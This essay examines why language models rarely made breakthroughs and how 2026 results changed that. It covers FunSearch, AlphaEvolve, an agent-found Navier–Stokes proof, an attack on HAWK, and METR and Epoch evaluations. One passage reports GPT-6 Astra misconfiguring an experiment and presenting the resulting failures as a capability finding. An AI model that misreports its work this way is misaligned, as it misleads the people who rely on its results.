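Andrew Wiles had read only a small part of the mathematics used to train a large language model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models trained on so much knowledge had never made a major breakthrough, and Gwern Branwen tried to answer in the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*. Breakthroughs are rare, but tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots by then, so Branwen thought there should have been at least a few.

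In 2026, models solved problems that experts had failed to solve for years. These results are still hard to compare with human work, because the models ran in far larger numbers than any human team and people had often already done part of the job.

### Branwen's daydreaming loop

Branwen points to two differences between people and models. People learn from their work, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Branwen compares the model to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced major new work. People also keep thinking between tasks, which may be why some insights come during a break, whereas a model does nothing until it receives another prompt.

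The proposed remedy is a background program that draws two ideas at random from a store and has a model look for a link that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a contradiction. Another model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the scores are high enough, the program adds the result to the store, where a later draw can combine it with another idea. Branwen thinks pairs are enough because an idea that needs three ingredients can form in two steps, provided that some pair of them was interesting enough to keep.

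A store of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million ideas make about 500 billion pairs, and each new idea adds another million. At 1,000 tokens per pair, processing every pair once would take about 500 trillion tokens, so the program could only sample a small fraction of the pairs.

Branwen guesses that daydreaming would multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20, taking the human brain as a rough guide. The same passage also mentions a hundredfold increase, so the figure is unreliable. Few users would pay even 20 times as much for an occasional insight, so Branwen expects AI companies to run the daydreaming loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

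The critic is the weak point of Branwen's proposal, which relies on judging being easier than creating, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. Valuable links are rare, so if the critic wrongly accepts even a tiny share of the worthless ideas, they will fill the store, and later draws will mostly combine worthless ideas with each other. A scoring model has the same problem when correct answers are rare. Branwen recognizes the danger and suggests that ideas might need outside review before the program saves them. A model may not be able to judge ideas accurately enough to prevent this, since the one that ranked research ideas for Si and colleagues agreed with human reviewers hardly more often than chance.

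### Search with a reliable checker

Google DeepMind had already built a similar search, FunSearch, for problems where an ordinary program can judge the answers. DeepMind published it in December 2023 and used it on the *cap set problem*, among others. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without any three of them lying on a line (lines wrap around the edges of the grid).

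The researchers wrote a program that built such a set by adding points in order of priority, and had a language model write the function that assigned the priorities. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and the model wrote a new one. The software ran each new function, counted the points in the resulting set, discarded functions that crashed or broke the rules, and stored the rest. It kept several separate populations of functions and sometimes restarted the worst ones with good functions from the others, so that the search wouldn't settle on one approach. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known set had 496.

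A run used about a million samples, nearly all of them useless. This did no harm, because counting points takes little computation and the count is always right. With Branwen's critic, a search of the same size would have lost the good function among bad ones that sounded promising.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used stronger models than FunSearch, could rewrite whole programs, and needed thousands of samples rather than millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 required when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent.

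FunSearch answered a narrow version of Patel's question before Branwen wrote about it, although few people would call a slightly larger cap set a major breakthrough. People also chose the problems and wrote the programs that checked the solutions. These problems suit a search because a better construction gets a higher score, so the software can improve it in small steps, whereas a half-finished proof has no such score.

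### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed within a finite time, an event called a *singularity* or *blowup*. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

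OpenAI's staff gave the agents a good deal of direction. They launched them on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem stating that the flow always stays smooth, and others the versions stating that it can break down. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version that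 had trained for longer.

None of these steps supplied a proof, and the ideas that Codex passed around came from the agents. But the staff shaped the search, particularly when they used the Euler result to decide where to put the most effort.

The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which already contained the most important human contribution. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists were looking for blowup with computer simulations, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method without computers in a 2021 dissertation. By 2023 the pair had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations by layering infinitely many well-behaved solutions to produce a singularity. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force was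 not. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so the agents had to overcome that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on related problems at the same time, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. They announced a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. The rumor that started OpenAI's effort was about them, though they had not solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's unpublished work, which had passed through OpenAI's products. According to Scientific American, he also alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wouldn't say whether the model's training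 had involved user data.

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw the work, recognized the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem, and pointed out that its own Euler proof needs no outside force. It said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Live Science later reported a firmer denial from OpenAI, which said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If hints from the pair's work did reach the model, the agents had less left to find than the size of the search suggests.

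Scientific American also noted that many experts had imagined the prize problem without an outside force, so some might see the proof as exploiting a loophole. It was unclear then whether the method would work without the force. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, again with extensive help from AI.

### HAWK and a weakened AES

A smaller search found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one of the company's researchers. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the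 expected work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement.

The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The model again built on earlier human work. Cryptographers had proved that an attack on HAWK would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in its mathematical structure, and the model found one. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics.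 Its author finds this especially worrying because there may be many similar weaknesses that nobody has had time to look for.

Two of the agents investigated the key idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. Extra agents can help in this way because only one of them has to persist with a good idea. But agents that share a model will often make the same mistake, so they help less than independent attempts would.

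Anthropic also had the model attack AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in a weakened form with seven of the usual ten rounds. In the first runs, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find and that the target would have to change. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. The researcher instead wrote that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. After three more short messages, mostly telling it to keep to the target and look for something worth publishing, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. By the end it had written about a billion tokens. The attack is still completely impractical and gives no reason to stop using AES.

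None of those messages contained any cryptography, so this is a very clear case of elicitation. But the researcher did suggest that a better attack might exist, and kept suggesting it when the model was about to give up.

The attack on AES was also much harder to check than the one on HAWK, because nobody can run it.

| | Navier–Stokes | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find | 88 hours | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
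| Estimated computing cost | Several million dollars | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Human direction | Staff divided the agents, moved them and shared ideas | One researcher, mostly managing the project | One researcher, who built a scaffold and sent short prompts |
| Check | 17 hours to write the proof in Lean | Working attack code | Two researchers for nearly a month |

### What a fair comparison has to match

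The model's sixty hours on HAWK can't be compared directly with the two years the design was open to review, because nobody knows how many hours experts spent looking for this particular weakness. The competition began with 40 candidates in 2023, so reviewers had plenty of other designs to attack. If ten experts had each spent a month on HAWK's symmetries, they might have found the attack too, or they might have found nothing. No experiment has tested this.

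Elapsed time also doesn't reflect the number of workers, so calling the Navier–Stokes result an 88-hour proof understates the work involved. If all 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. The true figure is lower because staff moved agents to the problem as the effort went on. Wiles's eight years come to perhaps 16,000 hours. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, though, because an agent writes far faster and much of what 10,000 agents write must repeat what others have written.

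Money is a better common measure. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives putting the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $50 per million tokens. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million. If a mathematician costs $200,000 a year with overheads, $6.5 million would pay for about 32 years of work. On the same assumption, the HAWK attack cost as much as half a year of a mathematician's work. Both look cheap compared with the work experts had already put into the two subjects, though most of that work also produced other things.

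Which of those two token counts to use depends on how the problem was chosen. OpenAI's staff started on several famous problems and then concentrated on the one that was going well. An estimate of the tokens needed to solve a famous problem should therefore include all 300 billion, including those used on problems the staff put aside. An estimate for Navier–Stokes specifically would count 130 billion, but nobody knew in advance that this was the right problem to pick.

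Histories of human discovery are also biased towards success, so a fair comparison must count failed searches by both humans and models. Anthropic lists several other ciphers where the model found something, sometimes only a small improvement, but doesn't say on how many it found nothing.

Mathematicians and models both need extensive preparation. Wiles spent more than a decade learning the subject, and training a leading model costs far more than any of these searches. This preparation can be used for more than one problem. A trained model can work on thousands of problems at once, so the training cost per problem may be small, while a mathematician can work on only a few in a lifetime. It therefore makes sense to leave out the training cost when deciding whether to run one more search, and to include it when asking whether building the model was worth the money. It would be unfair to count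 the mathematician's years of study but leave out the model's training.

Differences in tools are harder to adjust for. The agents had the published literature, computer algebra and the ability to run code, much as a modern researcher does, but they could also exchange 2.7 million messages in a few days. Buckmaster and Alpöge, the closest human competitors, also had help from AI models. The rumor gave OpenAI's staff a reason to think that a solution was within reach, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa never had.

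Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Finding the AES attack took a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn the field first. Even so, a comparison that counted only the time the model took to produce its answer would have missed most of the calendar time.

### Equal hours

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, controlled more of these conditions than any comparison based on famous discoveries can. It had seven tasks in AI research, such as making a program run faster or training a small model under unusual restrictions. People and agents worked in the same environments and could check their scores as they went. Sixty-one experts made a total of 71 eight-hour attempts.

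With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, had a large advantage at the start because they could test ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts. The experts spent part of their first two hours reading the code, but made better use of the time that followed.

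Which side scored higher therefore depended on the time limit. Agents also cost less for the same hours. An eight-hour agent run cost about $120 in tokens, while METR paid its experts about $1,900 on average. For the same money, an agent could have made about 15 attempts for each human attempt and kept the best, since the environment scored every attempt.

Those models are now two years old, and the finding that agents soon run out of useful things to do no longer holds up well. Newer agents have worked on Navier–Stokes for days instead of levelling off after a few hours. In AISI's tests at larger budgets, newer models also gained more from extra tokens on several benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

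METR has since tried a different design, in which people work with a model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and because both groups used a model, it doesn't show how either would compare with unaided experts. But the design holds human working time fixed, which is useful because human attention is now the scarce resource for many research groups.

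It is easy to score how fast a program runs, but research also involves deciding what to try, and there the evidence is less favorable to AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Work without a checker

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research, designing graphics and writing short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

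The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Careful evaluators try to avoid this mistake, and GPT-6 Astra made it even though it had read their papers.

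In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

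The models' failure on every task is less damning than it sounds, partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and a test that drops tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks they can't do yet. The graders also judged by Epoch's own taste, which any outsider, human or model, would need time to learn. The models' preference for their own work is harder to explain away, if one accepts that the human work was better.

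Models do better on other tests with human judges. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. In October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3 percent. Programs can't check some of this work, such as animation, so the lack of an automatic checker doesn't rule out professional-quality results. However, freelance projects come with a client's brief, which settles much of what a researcher has to decide alone.

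### Too little search, or too little judgement

Branwen attributed the missing breakthroughs largely to a lack of search. Models answered a question and stopped, whereas people kept thinking about it for years. The successes of 2026 give this explanation considerable support. AISI's researchers treated a million tokens as the usual budget for one problem in advanced mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes work used at least 130,000 times as many. Branwen's factor of 20 looks very small by comparison, although Branwen meant it as an average over everything a model does, not as an estimate for one famous theorem.

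However, a person had chosen every agent's target, and no program was drawing pairs of unrelated ideas, so the successes didn't come from daydreaming. The agents also got around part of the memory problem without continual learning, because they could read one another's messages and Codex carried the best ideas between groups. These results don't test whether undirected search would turn up questions worth asking.

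More search helps much less when the judge is poor. Suppose a model writes N drafts whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a judge picks the one it scores highest. If the judge's scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected quality of the chosen draft exceeds the average by

gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.85 for three draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.9 for ten thousand. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 who reads ten thousand drafts therefore gains about 0.8σ, slightly less than a perfect judge gains from three. Lean is close to a perfect judge of whether a proof is valid, so ten thousand agents were worth paying for. They would have been a poor investment for designing one of Epoch's charts.

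Search requires judgement even when a checker can verify the final result. Lean could confirm the finished proof, but it couldn't determine which unfinished approaches were worth pursuing. Either the agents or Codex must have sorted useful ideas from useless ones reasonably well, or the 2.7 million messages would not have produced a proof. Models therefore have some judgement without a checker, though they seem to have more of it in mathematics, where training can reward correct answers, than in deciding which experimental results matter.

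A proof can also pass a formal check without helping readers understand why the theorem is true. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", although Lean had verified the result. He apologized that one of the pair's own papers was "AI slop".

Epoch's findings fit both explanations. Relying on a first attempt is a failure to search, and a scaffold that required ten drafts might correct it. Preferring one's own work to a better version that is already available is a failure of judgement. The misread experiment looks like a failure of judgement too, because more tokens would have prevented the empty answers, but the model had to recognize the problem first.

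One way to separate a model's ability to produce good work from its ability to recognize it is to have the model write a hundred versions of the same piece, then let both the model and an expert choose the best. If the expert finds an acceptable version that the model passed over, the model could do the work but couldn't recognize it. If none of the versions is acceptable, better selection won't help. Si and colleagues ran a similar test on research ideas. A person choosing from the model's pool did somewhat better than the model, so the model's judgement was part of the problem. But most of the pool was repeated ideas, which better selection could not fix.
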